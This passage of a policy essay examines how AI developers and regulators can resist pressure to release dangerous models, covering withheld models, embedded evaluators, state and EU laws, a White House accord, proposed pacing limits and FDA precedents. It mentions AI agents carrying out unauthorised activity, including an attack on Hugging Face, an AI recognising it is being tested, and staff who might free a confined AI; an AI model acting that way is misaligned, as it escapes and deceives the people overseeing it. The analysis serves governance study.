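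GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a developer can resist pressure to release a model. OpenAI had a capable model, had planned a release date and had already paid for the training, but it withheld the model and has not announced a release since. It applied an internal standard that the public can't read, and no outsider is known to have confirmed either the fault or its absence from GPT-6.2. Withholding the model was also easier because OpenAI would have a better one to sell in seven weeks, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if every model it trained had the same fault.

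Google's hurried launch of Bard after ChatGPT's success is a clearer example of yielding to pressure than any of the cases from 2026, because no new evidence about safety seems to have prompted it.

The table includes only restraints that became public, and unreported cases could change the picture in either direction. A developer may have quietly abandoned a dangerous model years ago, which would make restraint look rarer and shorter than it is. Another may have overruled its worried staff and released a model on schedule, leaving no pause for outsiders to notice. Companies also choose which decisions to announce, and a pause reflects better on them than an ignored warning. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but the public has heard about only a few of those incidents.

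## Rules and institutions meant to withstand the pressure

A developer that pauses voluntarily can also resume when it chooses, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Anyone who wants restraint to last after the developer loses patience has to bind the developer in advance. That is difficult, because a promise of caution is much easier to make than to keep.

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how someone can make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it is no longer their best choice. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will build defences rather than let the houses flood. Similarly, a developer with weak models can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous one, but by the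 time it has one, it also has shareholders, customers and a close rival. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in 2026, had this weakness.

A commitment is more likely to hold if it has four features:

- a clear trigger, so that everyone can tell when it applies
- an outside judge, who decides whether the developer has met the conditions and gains nothing from the release
- a cost for breaking it that is larger than the gain
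- no power for the developer to rewrite it alone

The other three may achieve little without the last of these. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests to give early warning of it, before training a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published those tests, though it did state which abilities would call for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the main list of versions didn't mention it.

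Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should treat early commitments like the first version of a product and keep improving them. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. That is a good reason to allow revision, but not to let a company change a rule while it is deciding about a model the rule covers. A developer could prevent this by applying new rules only to models it hasn't started training.

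### Inside the company

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, that can halt a release if it isn't satisfied that the model is safe. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's authority a condition of letting the restructuring go ahead, so OpenAI can't quietly abolish it. But OpenAI hasn't published any conditions under which the committee must halt a release, so the decision depends on the members' judgement. They also know that most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their board seats when he returned.

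Anthropic relies on a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can't stop a release themselves, though they can appoint directors who would. The trust is supposed to resist pressure from shareholders, among others, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

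A company can also require several people to approve a release. This works well against a single guard who is corrupt, dying or in love with the AI, but less well against pressure on the whole company. Suppose three people must approve, and each has a 30% chance of refusing a dangerous model. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 66%. If they all respond in the same way to the chief executive and the share price, it is only 30%. Giving one approval to someone the chief executive can't dismiss would probably help more than adding a fourth colleague.

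Staff who object can resign, which matters to a company that depends on scarce researchers. But resignations also remove the people most likely to refuse next time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI safety, thought more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

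Legal protection lets employees who object keep their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law protects people guarding an AI when they report a danger but doesn't give them the power to stop it, so their warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

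### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would test finished models, examine how the company trained them, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

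Anthropic has partly kept the promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at the company, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

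Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the pledge has not fully held up in practice. He doesn't blame this on bad faith, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

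The evaluators' independence is also in question. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, explains that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they became partners in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie. The factories in Gujarat had also chosen and paid their own auditors, who reported readings more honestly after researchers ended that arrangement.

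METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That is a fair reason to want more than one evaluator, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse.

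No release depended on that verdict. Embedded evaluators can tell the public that a company has broken its word, which gives the company more reason to keep it, but they cannot block a model's release. Six people may also miss a lot. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than nobody. The bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can close the bank.

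### Laws and the White House Accord

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access or withdraw the model from the European market. To impose these measures, it needs evidence that the developer has broken its duties, or a serious and well-supported concern about a risk on a European scale. A developer that disobeys may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

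For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion. If breaking the rules were worth $500 million to the company, the full fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above one in three. So even a large fine is effective only if regulators can detect the breach and are willing to punish it.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop the release. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it does little about a dangerous model used only inside its developer's laboratory. It doesn't cover sales in America.

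American states have mostly required developers to publish information. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They may rewrite the framework but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

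New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's. The final act still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315 as a transparency bill too, and reports that Anthropic backed all three measures.

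Transparency gives outsiders evidence, but someone still has to refuse to release a dangerous model. In June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Such an agency could still leave much of the checking to the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

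The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. In June, President Trump signed an order on a voluntary review of frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported in August that the government hadn't published the details of the review.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord specifies no event that would stop a release, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company's own board committee is responsible for getting problems fixed, so the power to stop a release stays within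 the company.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does give evaluators and journalists a public promise to quote when a company falls short.

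A developer can also obey only the letter of a disclosure law. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Independent audits would help, but only if a bad audit had consequences.

Stronger federal law may not come soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, but Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

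### Proposals to slow down together

A law that binds every developer would also reduce the pressure of competition, since no developer would lose customers to a less careful rival. Several proposals from 2026 have the same aim. By August, staff across the frontier companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios reported that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued on X that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay.

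In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with China. He preferred regulation because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

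His second essay, in November, listed what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. The law might also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

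The waiting period has a clearer trigger than most of these ideas, and it would apply inside the laboratory, where the European rules hardly reach. But a 90-day wait doesn't in itself show that a model is safe, and it helps only if people use the time to learn more about the model. The proposal would let a qualified agency extend the wait, so it would still depend on an outside judge.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a trigger based on how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a stage called pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next in a test of N tokens, its loss is

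L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A lower number means better predictions. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms as above, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, without knowing which abilities they will be.

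Developers would promise not to cross a common limit, based on this and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman backed the idea and, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, linked it to the promise in the White House accord to develop common standards. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date.

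The measure also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed GPT-5.2, which could do far more. Developers also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. These are reasons to combine the measure with tests of what finished models can do, as Pachocki proposes. A staff member at METR, speaking for himself, thought the measure was much better than counting the computing power used in training, because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount.

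### Objections to joint limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals not to build better products looks like such an agreement. It may be illegal even if the rivals mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

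Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and think companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting deception leaves each company free to compete. Agreeing not to train above a certain level is much riskier in court because it restricts what customers can buy. If Congress or a regulator set the limit, the companies could comply without making an agreement among themselves.

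Some promises are easier to verify than others. An embedded evaluator can check whether a company waited 90 days, and could measure loss on a secret test that no developer had trained on. It would be harder to check that no team had found a way to make a weaker model much more capable. Verifying a rival government's promises is harder still, since China is unlikely to let American evaluators work in its laboratories.

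Rivals outside an agreement can take advantage of it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases broke no promise, since support for pacing doesn't commit Google to anything specific.

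Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each new American generation were delayed by a full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, a nine-month lead would last for three generations. It might last longer, because the American companies would keep working during the wait, and because followers learn from the leaders' models and would slow down somewhat too. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. So the American companies could accept a limited delay without China's agreement, but not an indefinite one.

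In September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei calls a hotline. It doesn't limit anyone's AI, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a government under a similar attack might assume that a foreign state had ordered it. A joint limit on AI looks much further off. Alberto quotes Trump's reply to the call for a slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", and an accusation by China's Global Times that Amodei wanted to preserve an American monopoly.

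Some American critics also think the plan would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative argues that only rich companies could afford to comply, and that rules would suppress open models. Supporters can point to laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden. Thresholds also exempt small companies that have little to lose and therefore more reason to gamble.

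Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the people winning it shouldn't regulate it. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of a video startup, told his followers that the danger lies with the regulator, because Amodei has no plan for keeping officials honest once they can switch off an AI. Both worries are reasonable, and both are reasons to have a public agency whose decisions companies and citizens can challenge in court. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go beyond pacing and outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

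### What drug regulators can refuse

Drug regulators have long refused valuable products while companies and patients pressed them for approval. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law let the company begin sales after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

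Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide held because she had legal authority, a publicly stated duty to judge safety and no stake in the sales. But her refusal blocked only sales. The company had already sent pills to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called testing, and some pregnant women took them. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and get explicit approval before selling it, and tightened control of trials. A law that covers only an AI's public launch would leave the same gap, because staff and selected customers could use the AI before then.

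The FDA still often refuses to approve new drugs. Leonard Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new kinds of drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them on the first attempt and about 74% eventually. No AI developer has to accept a similar rate of refusal from outsiders.

Pressure has changed the FDA, though. In 1988 AIDS activists besieged its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. The activists had a strong case. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir in only 42 days, and the drug helped make HIV treatable. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. FDA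 officials disputed the data in the first study, published in 2008, but a larger one in 2012 supported the finding.

Patients sometimes get a drug approved even when the regulator's reviewers object. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease in boys. The main trial had only 12 patients, and the agency's reviewers thought it hadn't shown that the drug worked. The FDA had the legal power to refuse, but that didn't stop families from pressing for approval. After their long campaign, the head of the agency's drug centre overruled the reviewers and approved the drug. This is close to Carl Feynman's story about the visitors who want more from the AI, except that the families were pleading with a public agency.

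An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FDA in some ways. Unlike a drug, an AI might change after its trial or recognise that it is in one. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, and the harm is mostly limited to people who took it, but a released AI might be harder to withdraw and its harm harder to contain. An AI agency would also depend on a handful of companies for much of its expertise. The history suggests that an agency with these powers could stop many unsafe releases for years at a time, but would gradually loosen its rules in response to organised demand.

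### Which pressures have a remedy

No single arrangement deals with every reason for release.

| Pressure | Remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors | An agency that must approve each release | Beneficiaries can lobby the agency, and frontier AI has no such agency yet |
| Competition | Limits that bind all large developers | Rivals abroad or below the threshold |
| Misplaced confidence | Evaluators who can publish freely | They can't stop a release and may share the company's blind spots |
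| Gradual loosening | Checks against the original written limits | Developers can rewrite the limits |
| One guard who sells, leaks or frees the AI | Access that takes several people | An order from the top |

Governments are especially hard to constrain because they write the rules and also want to use the AI. A court can protect a company from an unlawful demand, as one in California temporarily did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but not once the legislature has made the demand lawful.

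Almost no safeguard works against a desperate government. Requiring several approvals would stop one dying guard from releasing the AI, but a government that expects to lose a war can change its laws, replace its regulators and leave its treaties within days. Agreements that make war less likely would probably help more than any rule about AI.

Employees who feel moral sympathy for a confined AI also have few ways to act on it. SB 53 protects employees who report risks to human safety. Someone who believes the AI is suffering has no regulator to tell, and can only try to persuade the company, go to the press, or let the AI out. An independent body that heard such complaints would give that person a fourth choice, and it could investigate without releasing the AI.

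None of these rules applies when people stop overruling an AI's advice. Most of them require a decision only after an event such as a launch, a training run or a reported incident. An official who approves every recommendation creates no such event, and an evaluator looking for a breach would find every limit still in place.
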